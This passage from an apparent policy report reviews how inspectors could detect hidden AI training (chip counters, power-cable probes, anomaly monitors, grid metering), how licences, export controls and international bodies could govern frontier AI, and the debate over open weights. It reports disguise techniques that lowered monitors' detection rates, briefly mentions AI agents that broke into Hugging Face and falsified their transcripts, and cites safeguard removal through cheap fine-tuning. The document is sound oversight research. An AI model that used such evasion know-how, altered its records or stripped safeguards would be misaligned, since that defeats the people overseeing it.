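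### Counters built into the chip

Rahman and Tajdari (2026) tested whether the counters that NVIDIA already builds into its GPUs, the usual type of AI chip, are enough to detect hidden training (*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*). They took nine readings a second, including power, temperature and memory use, none of which reveals a model's weights or data. Their 1,404 runs took about 117 GPU-hours on nine types of GPU, from a laptop card to the largest data-centre chips. The runs included AI training, chatbots, video rendering, cryptocurrency mining and scientific simulations.

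They used labelled examples to fit a classifier, a program that sorts recordings into categories. It distinguished training from other work with 98.2% accuracy in half-minute stretches, and wrongly flagged 3.06% of the stretches without training as containing it. On undisguised work, it was over 99% accurate even for a type of GPU that was not in its examples. Inspectors would need a classifier that works on unfamiliar chips, since new ones come out every year.

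Rahman and Tajdari then spent five rounds disguising training and refitting the classifier to catch it. Once the classifier had examples of a disguise, it caught every run that used that disguise. Its detection rate against unfamiliar disguises averaged about 92%, but fell to 43% in the worst case, when the evader knew how an earlier version of the classifier worked. Training spread across several GPUs was harder to hide, and the classifier caught at least 99.6% of it. This is encouraging because frontier training uses thousands of GPUs, but the experiment never used more than eight, all in one machine.

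The method assumes that nobody has falsified the counter readings. A cloud company could use it on its customers fairly soon, because the company controls the software that reads the counters. Using it on a rival state's data centre would be much harder, because the operator controls that software and could report false readings. Inspectors would need tamper-resistant hardware, and Ansari reports no working prototypes of on-chip meters.

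### A probe on the power cable

Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, avoided using the operator's software. They clamped a coil around the power cables of one NVIDIA H200, a data-centre GPU, and measured changes in the current 10 million times a second. Their 930 five-second recordings covered 17 open-weight models and 25 non-AI tasks.

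Their classifier distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy on models that weren't in its training data. Labelling every workload as training would have been 55% accurate. The classifier's accuracy stayed above 92% when they kept only one in 256 readings, so inspectors may be able to use a slower probe.

Gargiulo and Kulp also made 680 recordings of disguised training. The classifier caught at least 99% of the recordings for each of three unfamiliar disguises, but only 48–88% for a fourth. An extra rule that looked for signs of the weight update raised this to at least 98%. However, they wrote the rule with that disguise in mind, and a real evader would switch to a different one. The disguises cut training speed by 28–69%, so a three-month run would take about four to ten months.

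The probe needs physical access to the hardware, probably with inspectors or guards on site all the time. Gargiulo and Kulp haven't shown that a classifier fitted on one H200 works on another, let alone on a different kind of chip.

### A monitor that knows only permitted work

Both classifiers depend on examples of training, so inspectors have to guess how an operator might disguise it. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested a monitor that needs no such examples. Kimpson recorded a GPU's supply current while it did permitted work (reading prompts, generating answers or sitting idle) and fitted a model to those recordings alone. The monitor flags anything that looks different from the permitted work.

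The experiment used one H200 GPU and a small model with 168 million parameters. It produced 62 runs and 23.4 hours of recordings, which the monitor examined in five-second windows. The monitor raised an alarm when three out of five consecutive windows looked unfamiliar. It flagged at least 99.9% of the windows that contained prohibited training, including training disguised in any of five ways.

On a separate test day, Kimpson hid 192 episodes of training, each lasting between five seconds and four minutes, among permitted work. The recording cut four short. The monitor caught all the other 188, with a median delay of 3.0 seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

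The test-day results are more convincing than the 99.9%, which Kimpson measured on recordings from the development stage. But all 188 episodes used the same kind of disguise, and nobody adapted the disguises to fool this particular monitor.

This monitor was also in alarm 99.8% of the time when the GPU did undeclared work unrelated to AI, so an alarm doesn't mean that the GPU is training a model. That is correct behaviour if the agreement requires operators to declare all work, but somebody still has to find out what the undeclared work was.

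The monitor also depends on an accurate reference. If an honest operator leaves out a permitted task, the monitor may sound an alarm almost constantly while that task runs, which at least makes the mistake obvious. A corrupted reference is far more dangerous. It can prevent the monitor from detecting hidden training and cause no alarms on permitted work, so a lack of alarms doesn't prove that the monitor is working. Kimpson recommends that inspectors witness the reference recordings and regularly test the monitor with prohibited work that resembles what a cheating operator would run.

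The reference also needs recordings from more than one day. When Kimpson used about four minutes of recordings from a single day as the reference, the monitor flagged 29% of the same permitted work on other days. With the full reference, which included recordings from several days, the monitor flagged 0.6% of that work on the test day.

### From one GPU to 100,000

If each GPU in a data centre of 100,000 produced one false alarm every 8.8 hours, inspectors would receive about 11,400 false alarms an hour. If each alarm took ten minutes to check, 1,900 people would have to be checking them at all times. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier would do no better, since its 3.06% error rate means wrongly flagging about 3,000 GPUs in any half-minute.

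The 11,400 figure is very uncertain because it comes from a single false alarm. If false alarms occur at random at a steady rate, the 95% range for that rate runs from one in about 350 hours to one in 1.6 hours. The alarm came while the GPU was idle, as it was for 8.35 of the 8.8 hours. The GPU spent only 28 minutes generating answers, with no false alarms, so the test provides little data on the work that a busy data centre mostly does.

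| Basis for the rate | False alarms per GPU-hour | Alarms per hour from 100,000 GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| One alarm in 8.8 hours | 0.11 | 11,400 |
| 95% range around that rate | 0.003–0.63 | 290–63,000 |
| Kimpson's upper bound for idle time | 0.6 | 60,000 |
| Kimpson's upper bound for generating answers | 6.3 | 630,000 |

A longer test would give a more precise estimate of the false-alarm rate. If 1,000 GPUs did permitted work for 12.5 days (300,000 GPU-hours) without a false alarm, that would show with 95% confidence that the rate is below one per 100,000 GPU-hours. The whole data centre would then produce at most about one false alarm an hour. A cooperative company could run such a test during normal operations. The test would also show whether false alarms come in bursts, for example when a software update changes the work of thousands of GPUs at once.

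Inspectors could monitor a random sample of GPUs instead of all of them. At Kimpson's observed rate, 200 randomly chosen GPUs would produce about 23 false alarms an hour. A hidden training run on 5,000 of the 100,000 GPUs would use about ten of the monitored ones on average, with about a 1 in 30,000 chance of using none. Sampling works only if the operator can't find out which GPUs are monitored. It also works badly for small runs, since a run on 100 GPUs would have about an 82% chance of using no monitored ones.

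Combining evidence over time also helps. Kimpson's false alarm lasted about 15 seconds at most, whereas a large hidden run could keep setting off several monitors for weeks. Inspectors could ignore brief, isolated alarms if they were willing to miss some brief violations.

*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) tested a more formal way to do this on simulated power readings from a whole facility. The detector wrongly flags 1% of five-minute windows, so acting on every flag would produce about three false alarms a day. To avoid this, it keeps a running score that starts at 1. A window as suspicious as the top 1% of innocent ones multiplies the score by 5, while a typical innocent window multiplies it by about 0.7. The alarm sounds when the score passes 1,000. Five very suspicious windows in a row are enough to reach that from the starting score, while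 an innocent facility's score tends to shrink.

In 2,000 simulated days of permitted work, this method raised three false alarms, but it was slower to respond. It caught 44% of the best-disguised runs within an hour and 87% within a day. It missed the rest, though the disguise roughly doubled the compute that training needed. The method could raise more false alarms at a real facility, where one unusual but permitted task might affect many windows in a row.

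Most of the remaining alarms shouldn't require a visit. Software could first compare each alarm with the operator's log, and inspectors could then ask to rerun the declared work. If these steps explained 99% of the 23 alarms an hour from the sampled GPUs, inspectors would have five or six a day to investigate. Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly under nuclear safeguards, which starts an inquiry but doesn't prove a violation.

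### Evidence for clusters and countries

The evidence is strongest for single chips, where all three experiments measured real hardware. But the researchers chose the permitted work and wrote the disguises themselves. A commercial data centre runs many models whose software and customers keep changing. Kimpson didn't test how large the reference would have to become to cover such a data centre.

A simulation by Kimpson, Baker and Graham suggests that one meter on a facility's power supply could be enough to detect training across a whole cluster. Chips that train a model together repeat a cycle of computing and exchanging results about once a second, so their power draw pulses. The meter needs to take at least two readings a second to pick up the pulses. When nobody tried to disguise the training, the detector caught at least 96% of the simulated runs from a single five-minute window of readings.

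Training may be easier to detect on a cluster than on a single chip, because all the chips pause together. The resulting pulse is only about 0.4% of the power draw of a single A100, an older NVIDIA GPU, but about 30% in published descriptions of large training runs. But Kimpson and colleagues haven't yet measured a real cluster from outside, or checked their model of ordinary customer traffic against real readings. A power meter is also better at recognising training than at measuring how much computing took place. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) found that power readings alone only weakly limit how much work can be hidden, though the limit is tighter if inspectors can rerun the declared work.

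Network recording is at an earlier stage. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* describes a device that would compute a hash of everything entering or leaving a cluster. Inspectors would receive only the hashes, but could later require the operator to produce the data behind any of them for checking in a secure facility. Each side would supply some of the device's parts and monitor the other side's parts through optical splitters, which copy the light in a fibre, so neither would have to trust the other's processors.

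So far, the researchers have run only a Python simulation, which handled about 39 megabits a second. A typical link at the edge of a data centre carries 100 gigabits a second, about 2,500 times as much. The researchers haven't built the hardware, although stock exchanges and military networks already use similar components. They expect a demonstration to take a small team a few months.

Their calculations for a full-scale system look promising. With 3,200 random checks, inspectors would have a 96% chance of catching an operator who misreported 0.1% of its records. Storing a year's data from 100,000 GPUs, even very inefficiently, would take about €22.5 million worth of hard drives, less than 1% of the cost of such a data centre.

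The device wouldn't stop hidden training, but it would make it hard to get the results out of the building. The largest remaining gap is that inspectors can't always reproduce a model's answers exactly, so data could be hidden in the outgoing traffic. The experiments in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) could help close this gap. Modern systems gave identical answers, bit for bit, when the verifier knew the key conditions under which they had run.

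Researchers have analyzed verification across a whole country but have not tried it. In *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, Parshall (2026) calculates from American grid and building data that even a hidden site with 16 H100 chips would use as much electricity as about 20 households, around the clock. A site with its own meter would be easy to spot, but to find one behind a larger business's meter, inspectors would have to visit likely hosts. In many scenarios, this would take about as many visits as the roughly 30,000 workplace-safety inspections the United States carries out each year.

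This kind of search has a precedent. BC Hydro, a Canadian utility, compared the power entering its lines with the power its meters recorded to find cannabis growers who were stealing electricity. Parshall estimates that their sites drew about as much power as 16 AI chips, and the utility eventually cut the theft by more than 80%. BC Hydro wanted to find the growers, but a government hiding its own training run could falsify the grid data. The method is therefore better suited to catching private evaders, unless the agreement lets foreign inspectors install their own meters.

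## Licences, staged release and penalties

A power meter can reveal a secret training run, and a test can reveal that a model helps people break into hospital computer systems, but someone with authority still has to act on the finding. Their options depend on whether the developer has released the model and whether anyone has broken a rule.

### Before release, during use and after a breach

A licensing requirement makes an activity illegal until a regulator permits it. The developer has to show that its model is safe enough, rather than the regulator having to show that it is dangerous. A mandatory risk assessment is weaker, because the developer has to look for dangers and record them but can go ahead without approval. A waiting period bars the developer from using a new model for some purpose until a fixed time has passed. This gives people time to find problems without anyone having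 to judge in advance how dangerous the model is.

A developer can limit a new model to vetted customers at first, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.6, and can withdraw it if something goes wrong. Cloud companies can check who is renting large numbers of chips. Developers can also label each AI agent's internet traffic with an identifier that shows who is responsible for the agent. Penalties for breaking the rules range from fines to shutting down a data centre.

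| Tool | Who acts | On what evidence | Who is out of reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licence | National regulator | Test results, safety case | Foreign developers; models below the threshold |
| Mandatory risk assessment | Developer | Its own tests | A developer that avoids looking |
| Waiting period | Developer, with inspectors checking | Training dates and usage logs | Foreign rivals; thieves who copy the weights |
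| Vetted customers first | Developer | Customer's identity and purpose | The developer's own staff; anyone with the weights |
| Cloud identity checks | Cloud company | Identity documents, size of the job | States and companies with their own chips |
| Agent identifiers | Developer and the sites its agents visit | A signed label | Agents built on open weights |
| Withdrawal | Developer, sometimes under orders | An incident or new test result | Anyone with a copy |
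| Fines | Regulator or court | Proof of a violation | Governments; companies that gain more than they pay |
| Liability | Victims or prosecutors | Harm and fault | Companies too poor to pay for the damage |
| Loss of market access | Importing countries | Failure to meet their rules | Developers that don't sell there |
| Denial of chips | Countries that make chips | The buyer's identity or conduct | Buyers with a stockpile or domestic supplier |
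| Shutdown | Host government | A dangerous or undeclared run | Hidden sites; the host government itself |

Some of these tools depend on details that are easy to get wrong. A customer who wants 10,000 chips can rent 1,000 under each of ten names, so cloud companies would have to compare their records to detect this. Agent identifiers would have helped in July 2026, when OpenAI took a week to recognise the Hugging Face attackers as its own agents. But agents that falsified their transcripts might also have removed an identifier they could edit, so the company's network equipment would have to attach it.

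Fines can be too small to deter violations. The EU's AI Act allows fines on makers of general-purpose models of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of $50 billion, the maximum is $1.5 billion. If regulators catch half of all violations, the expected fine is at most $750 million, and a company that expects to earn more than that by launching early still has a financial incentive to break the rule. Losing access to the European market would cost it far more than the fine.

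Liability can't cover a catastrophe that costs more than the company is worth. Amodei wants companies to remain liable for harm they carelessly cause, even if they obeyed every AI regulation, but he doesn't think liability is enough on its own. Mowshowitz (2026) agrees on both points in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

### Certifying countries

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager et al., 2023) proposes an international organisation that would certify countries instead of companies or models. The organisation would set minimum standards for regulating AI and check whether each country's laws and regulators met them. The countries would do the licensing and testing themselves.

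Suppose Brazil's regulator meets the standards and Brazil gets a certificate, but a neighbouring country is refused one because it lets developers skip the tests. Certified countries then refuse to import products made with the neighbour's AI, and they can refuse to sell the neighbour specialised chips. Certification could require these trade limits, in which case Brazil would risk losing its own certificate if it ignored them. The ozone treaty used similar limits against countries that didn't join.

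The organisation could be fairly small, because its staff would assess regulators rather than test frontier models. Companies could also keep their secrets from foreign inspectors. But customs officers can't tell by looking at a car whether an uncertified country's model helped to design it, and a chatbot doesn't pass through a port. The proposal covers only civilian AI, so it would leave out a military project to build the same dangerous model.

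The trade threat also works best against small countries. If the United States lost its certificate, the other members would have to give up American models and many American products, so some would probably find a reason to renew it.

### The employees' letter and Amodei's outline

*Pacing the Frontier* came out on 28 July 2026 with 1,134 signatures from staff at companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, according to Stan (2026), in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". It asks for the option to slow down but not for a slowdown. Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI signed it. The statement proposes no threshold, agency or penalty, so people with very different plans could sign it.

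In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) complains that nobody knows what pacing means or how it would work. He expects governments to attempt it anyway, and worries that they will adopt a flawed version if nobody has prepared a better one.

Amodei's November outline gives some of the missing detail, but only for one country. A company would have to complete a risk assessment each time it began training a new frontier model or using one internally. Government agencies, or outside organisations they license, would test the model. Evaluators with roughly the same access as employees would work inside the company and check that its safeguards operated as described. If the risk to the public was unacceptable, the government could block a release, internal use or a training run.

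In June, Anthropic's CEO called for mandatory tests for risks from cyberattack, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). Anthropic's legislative framework would have an agency review, at least once a year, which developers the rules cover. Courts and set procedures would limit the agency's discretion.

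Under the proposal, a company that finished a much more capable model would have to wait 60 or 90 days before using it to improve later frontier models. An agency could extend the wait substantially. A company might avoid the wait by improving its models in small steps, none of which counts as a significant gain. Lifland's estimate of a two-month delay assumes that the wait applies to every incremental improvement, which he calls a generous assumption.

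Anthropic has tried milder versions of these measures itself. Its 14-day wait is much shorter than the one Amodei recommends for everyone. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) presents this difference as a sign of the competitive pressure on the company. Anthropic also postponed the first stage of training its next model from November to January, moved staff to security work and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems.

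Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Amodei called that six-week delay "very substantial" because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. In Lifland's model, the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks this is a slight underestimate. Both could be right, because a company can give up much of its lead while its other research continues almost as fast as before. The security fixes are a separate benefit, and may matter more than the delay if they stop someone from stealing the weights.

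Lifland supports the government's power to block models, since the alternative is to trust companies to weigh the public's risk against their own profit. But he expects disputes over individual decisions, because nobody can yet measure the risk well. He would rather limit the compute that companies use for AI research. Compute is easier to measure than danger, although a fixed limit would also slow harmless work.

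To deal with Chinese developers, Amodei proposes coordinating with China on safety while restricting its access to chips. Mowshowitz reports that Amodei supports the MATCH, AI Overwatch and Chip Security bills for this purpose. Critics call Amodei's domestic plan regulatory capture.

### An agreement to prevent superintelligence

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a halt that could last for decades. It defines superintelligence as AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. The agreement would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. People could keep using existing AI.

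The ban would start well below today's frontier. DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B, which anyone can download, took about 4 × 10²⁴ and 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody knows how much training produces a dangerous model, and because better algorithms will produce more capable models with the same compute.

Nobody would be allowed to keep more than 16 H100s, or their equivalent, outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. If each performed 10¹⁵ operations a second, they would pass the approval threshold of 10²² operations in about a week but would take two years to reach the ban threshold of 10²⁴. So a small group could evade the approval rule fairly easily, but would struggle to complete a banned run.

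More efficient training would weaken this protection, so the agreement would also restrict research that advances towards superintelligence or makes cheating harder to detect. Inspectors would check compliance partly through interviews and whistleblowers. The research restriction is the most intrusive part of the proposal because it limits what scientists may study as well as what companies may build.

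The United States and China would lead a council that governs the agreement and could later admit other states. Members would use sanctions, visa bans and export controls on chips and chip-making equipment against holdouts, and would disrupt a dangerous project if necessary. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause alone would gain about six months before a Chinese company caught up. A pause by both countries without enforcement elsewhere would probably gain a couple of years.

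They acknowledge that the agreement would give up useful new AI and the American lead, risk leaking secrets through inspections, hurt industry and financial markets, and create some opportunities for authoritarian abuse. They also concede that the political will doesn't exist yet.

| | Certification of countries | Amodei's outline | Superintelligence agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers a constraint | Inadequate national regulation | An unacceptable risk, or a large gain in ability | Training above a compute threshold; banned research |
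| Who decides | An international organisation | A national agency | A council led by the United States and China |
| Main penalty | Loss of trade in AI products and chips | Blocked training or release | Sanctions, denial of chips, disruption |
| Largest gap | Military projects and great powers | Foreign developers | Hidden chips and research |

The main disagreement is about whether anyone can tell that a very advanced model is safe. Scher and colleagues think nobody, including regulators and international standards bodies, knows how to align such a model, so a licensing agency would have no sound basis for granting a licence. Amodei believes companies can build AI safely and says Anthropic would stop building it if it came to believe otherwise. He calls a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build advanced AI first.

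If Scher and colleagues are right about alignment, running licensing better would improve the records of mistakes without preventing them. A ban lasting decades, however, would delay much medical progress for little benefit if Amodei is right. The certification scheme could in principle be used under either view, since its members could agree to certify only countries that enforce a ban.

### The United States in 2026

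On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which set up a voluntary framework for testing frontier models. Developers can give the government confidential access to a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. An earlier draft allowed up to 90 days, according to *Trump Signs Executive Order for AI Testing*. The order does not authorise "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting", but NYU Stern's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* argues that it still creates a government benchmark for recognising when a model has crossed a dangerous threshold, which a mandatory system would need.

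Ten days later the Commerce Department sent Anthropic an "is-informed" letter, a notice that a particular company needs a licence to export something. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls this an unprecedented use of export controls, because the letter covered access to a model as well as the model itself. Anthropic needed a licence before any foreign person anywhere, including its own foreign employees, could use Mythos 5 or Fable 5.

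*How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) explains that Anthropic disabled both models for everyone, including Americans, because it couldn't check every user's nationality in real time. Commerce later authorised release to specific trusted partners. On 30 June it told Anthropic that a licence was "no longer required", according to *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Cyber Security News, 2026), and the models returned on 1 July.

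By then some observers had concluded that the voluntary framework wasn't voluntary. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), published on 26 June, described it as an involuntary approval system, citing the loss of Fable and the limits on GPT-5.6. The Center for American Progress later called it "voluntary" in name only. Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) argued in Lawfare that the United States now had a de facto licensing system.

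That description seems right about the pressure on companies, since a developer that has watched a competitor lose its best products for 18 days will find it hard to refuse a request for early access. But under a proper licensing system, developers also know when they need a licence and what they must show to get one. The administration hadn't published the framework when Conner wrote in October, so outsiders couldn't tell which models it covered. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* suggests keeping the tests classified but publishing a compute or capability threshold, so that developers at least know whether the government will review their models.

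In *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State*, Heath (2026) objects that the order relies on broad executive discretion and bypasses ordinary rulemaking. An administration could use that discretion to block a dangerous model, punish a company it dislikes or approve a favoured company's model too quickly. Without published criteria, outsiders would struggle to tell which of these it was doing.

The episode shows that one government can cut off access to a closed model worldwide almost immediately, without a treaty. The US government could do this because Anthropic is an American company that kept the weights on servers it controlled. Customers in other countries lost and then regained access without their governments having any say. Those governments now have a reason to want either a share in such decisions or models that the US can't switch off.

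The action also cut off Americans, whom Anthropic could have kept serving if it had been able to check users' nationality. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises companies to consider whether they need such checks. These checks would make the next order less disruptive for domestic users, and perhaps easier for a government to issue.

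Conner also asks whether the framework prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, British or Japanese institutes might have to rely on American test results they can't reproduce, and the American system would control global releases without helping other countries check them.

### Open weights

The June order would have achieved little if Anthropic had already published the weights, because nobody could have recalled the copies. A licensing requirement would therefore have to prevent either publication or the training run itself.

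In the United States, requiring a licence to publish model weights might conflict with the constitutional protection of free speech. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) concludes that this protection probably covers a model's algorithms but not its weights. Even so, it would class limits on open release as a prior restraint, a government order that stops speech before publication, which American courts rarely allow. *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* (Thorlin, 2026) finds that recent rulings leave the federal government little room to regulate open-weight models. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) recommends building speech protections into any licensing system, whether or not weights turn out to be speech. Courts have required quick decisions and prompt judicial review in licensing systems for other kinds of speech.

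*The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) argues that restricting open weights makes the world less safe. Most countries can't train their own frontier models. The United States has about three-quarters of the world's GPU cluster performance and China about 15%, and only 30 countries have public cloud regions with GPUs. Open weights let countries without their own frontier models adapt one to their languages and institutions without sending their data abroad. If rich countries cut off that supply without replacing it, Gomes expects users to turn to unauthorised tools, foreign cloud companies and suppliers outside Western rules, where nobody is watching for abuse.

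Gomes supports this with evidence from other restrictions. American prosecutors broke up a network that had smuggled at least $160 million worth of NVIDIA chips despite export controls. In a survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, 69% suspected or knew that employees were using AI tools their organisations had prohibited.

Closed models can be tampered with too. In one experiment, researchers weakened the safeguards of GPT-3.5 Turbo, which its developer let customers fine-tune, using ten training examples and for less than $0.20. Gomes proposes putting the controls in hardware instead, with chips that can prove what they are running and an international body somewhat like the nuclear inspectorate to oversee them.

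Gomes makes a good case against restricting ordinary open models, but a much weaker one for publishing the first model that can help a novice make a virus. Chip smuggling and office workers' use of unapproved chatbots show that people evade restrictions when a substitute exists, but there is no substitute to download if nobody has published a model with the dangerous ability.

A company that offers fine-tuning can inspect the training examples, reject the job or stop offering the service, so the fine-tuning experiment doesn't show that open and closed models are equally risky. Nobody has these controls over downloaded weights, and UK AISI found that a few dozen examples can remove a model's safeguards in minutes. The hardware controls would take years to introduce, and they wouldn't cover the older chips and home computers that already run open models.

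A narrow restriction would meet most of Gomes' concerns. Developers could still publish models below the capability threshold, and poorer countries could get subsidised access to more dangerous models through monitored cloud services. Gomes accepts that this would keep more of the activity open to audit. But those countries wouldn't be fully independent, because a foreign company or government could still cut them off.

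The restriction gives people time to prepare only until any other developer publishes an equally capable model. Open models are less than a year behind closed ones, which may be long enough to repair vulnerable software but probably not to prepare every country for an engineered pandemic. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, published R1 in January 2025 despite severe American limits on its access to chips, and Amodei's outline would have provided no power to stop it. A certification system could have threatened China's trade, and the superintelligence agreement would have prohibited the training run, but only if China had joined or the other members had been willing to confront it.

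## Who would run it, and which governments agree

Someone would have to employ the inspectors, keep the chip registry and decide when a country loses its certificate. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho et al., 2023) describes four bodies that could share this work: a commission of scientists, an organisation that sets standards and might monitor compliance, a partnership that spreads access to advanced AI, and a joint project for safety research. *International AI Institutions* (Maas and Villalobos, 2023) reviews the wider literature and identifies seven models, adding forums for political agreement, coordination of national policies, and emergency response.

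Most proposals copy a familiar organisation. Chesterman (2026), in *Architecture Without an Architect?*, names three popular models: the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites; CERN, the European physics laboratory; and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate science.

| Design | Usual model | What states must provide | What it could do without the United States and China |
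|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific panel | IPCC | Experts and a small budget | Nearly all its work, except see inside their companies |
| Standards and monitoring agency | IAEA | Access for inspectors and some control over their own companies | Write standards; inspect about a tenth of the largest AI machines |
| Joint research laboratory | CERN | Money, chips and researchers | Study the safety of open models |
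| Benefit-sharing body | Vaccine funds | Models, compute or money | Share open models and pooled compute |
| Network with no centre | The internet's technical bodies | Willingness to take part | Compare methods and exchange warnings among members |

### What each design asks of governments

Governments can accept a scientific panel, whose members only advise, much more easily than a monitoring agency. The United States and China together have 90% of the computing power in the world's top 500 AI supercomputers, according to UN News' *‘The science is here’*. If every other country joined an agency and those two stayed out, its inspectors could inspect only the remaining 10% of that computing power. The agency could still write standards, and its members could refuse to buy models that didn't meet them.

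*Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the British think tank Chatham House, explains why the United States and China might both stay out. The United States hosts many of the largest AI companies and can regulate them at home if it wants to, so it has no incentive to accept international limits. China can't accept verification that gives outsiders access to confidential weights and training processes. Better technology could weaken China's objection, but it wouldn't address the American one. In the trusted cluster that Baker and colleagues propose, for example, inspectors would receive a short verdict and never hold the weights.

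A joint laboratory that studied safety would need permission from companies to examine their frontier models. If it trained its own frontier model, it would need tens of thousands of chips and might become another competitor. A laboratory limited to open models would avoid both problems. Its findings could still be useful, since open models are less than a year behind the best closed ones.

A benefit-sharing body could give countries without frontier developers a reason to accept safety rules. Kenya, for instance, might agree to register its chips in return for cheap access to a strong model. The body would have to provide that access through monitored servers instead of handing out the weights. But the strongest models are American, so the body would have less to offer without American help.

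Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues (2025), in *Network architecture for global AI policy* (Brookings Institution), think it is premature to look for a central body. They favour a "network of networks" in which existing bodies each do part of the work. If one body fails, another may carry on, and governments can learn from the experiments that succeed. Their model is the internet, which has no central governing body; a loose group of organisations keeps its addresses and protocols compatible. Kerry and colleagues concede that engineers later had to fix weaknesses in the internet's security and privacy.

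A network works well for testing and incident reporting. Ten institutes that try different tests for the same danger will probably learn more than one institute would, and a warning sent by three routes is more likely to arrive. A network works much less well for limiting training, since a developer can avoid the limit if even one country doesn't enforce it. Kerry and colleagues were also considering a wider set of problems, including bias, false content and unequal access, where a failed experiment does limited damage.

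None of these designs explains why anyone would build it. Chesterman makes this criticism of Maas's later book on AI governance, which uses the word "we" more than 400 times. States control markets and strategic supplies, while a few companies decide what to build, how fast, and with what safeguards. Both may have little incentive to use their power for a common end. Chesterman writes that governments discussing the matter at a UN summit in 2024 did not want an ambitious institution and had no money for one.

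### What exists

| Body | Mandate | Members | Powers | Main output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel | Assess AI's opportunities, risks and impacts | 40 experts | None over states or companies | Preliminary report, July 2026 |
| UN Global Dialogue | Discuss AI governance | 163 countries sent delegations in 2026 | None | Co-chairs' summary |
| Council of Europe convention | Keep AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law | States that ratify it, including non-European ones | Binds its parties | Treaty, open for signature since September 2024 |
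| World AI Cooperation Organization | Promote cooperation and global governance | 29 founding countries | None announced at the signing | Founding agreement, July 2026 |

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in 2025. Its members come from every region and serve in a personal capacity, so no government can instruct them. The United Nations (2026) released the panel's preliminary report on 1 July. The report covers seven fields, from the science of AI to child safety, so catastrophic risk is only part of its subject. A full report will follow in 2027. The panel also issues shorter briefs between reports, including one in September that described the break-in at Hugging Face.

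The panel found no scientific guarantee that AI agents will follow their instructions, and no reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems. It also counted dozens of governance instruments already in use, but found them fragmented and rarely evaluated for effectiveness. Countries therefore have little evidence for deciding which instrument to copy.

Governments heard these findings at the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. More than 3,000 people attended, including over 60 ministers, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. Participants repeatedly raised unequal access to AI, weak national capacity, human rights and the protection of children. The co-chairs' summary records these discussions and doesn't commit anyone to act. The next session is in New York in May 2027.

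The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member countries that is separate from the EU, has produced a convention, the only one of the four that creates legal duties specifically about AI. Those duties apply only to countries that ratify it, so the United States' signature in 2024 doesn't by itself oblige it to carry them out. The convention excludes national defence and lets parties exempt activities that protect their national security. A government could therefore comply with it while its army built a model that no outsider had tested.

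China's World AI Cooperation Organization is newer and will have its headquarters in Shanghai. Twenty-nine countries, including Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan, Kazakhstan and Laos, signed its founding agreement there on 16 July, according to *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) by Xinhua, China's state news agency. Xinhua lists the organisation's aims as making AI "beneficial, safe and fair" but mentions no inspectors, budget or voting rules.

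Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026), in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, compared its proposed design with 14 other AI governance bodies and instruments. They scored the emphasis that each one places on several principles from 0 to 1, then calculated:

orientation = (sovereignty + development + openness) − (rights + safety)

China's organisation scored +2.0, the UN panel and Dialogue together 0, the Council of Europe convention −1.5 and the EU's AI Act −2.0. Any sovereign state could join China's organisation, without the test of shared values that many Western-led bodies apply. No existing multilateral body combined that openness with a focus on development. Guey and colleagues see the organisation as the start of a second centre of AI governance.

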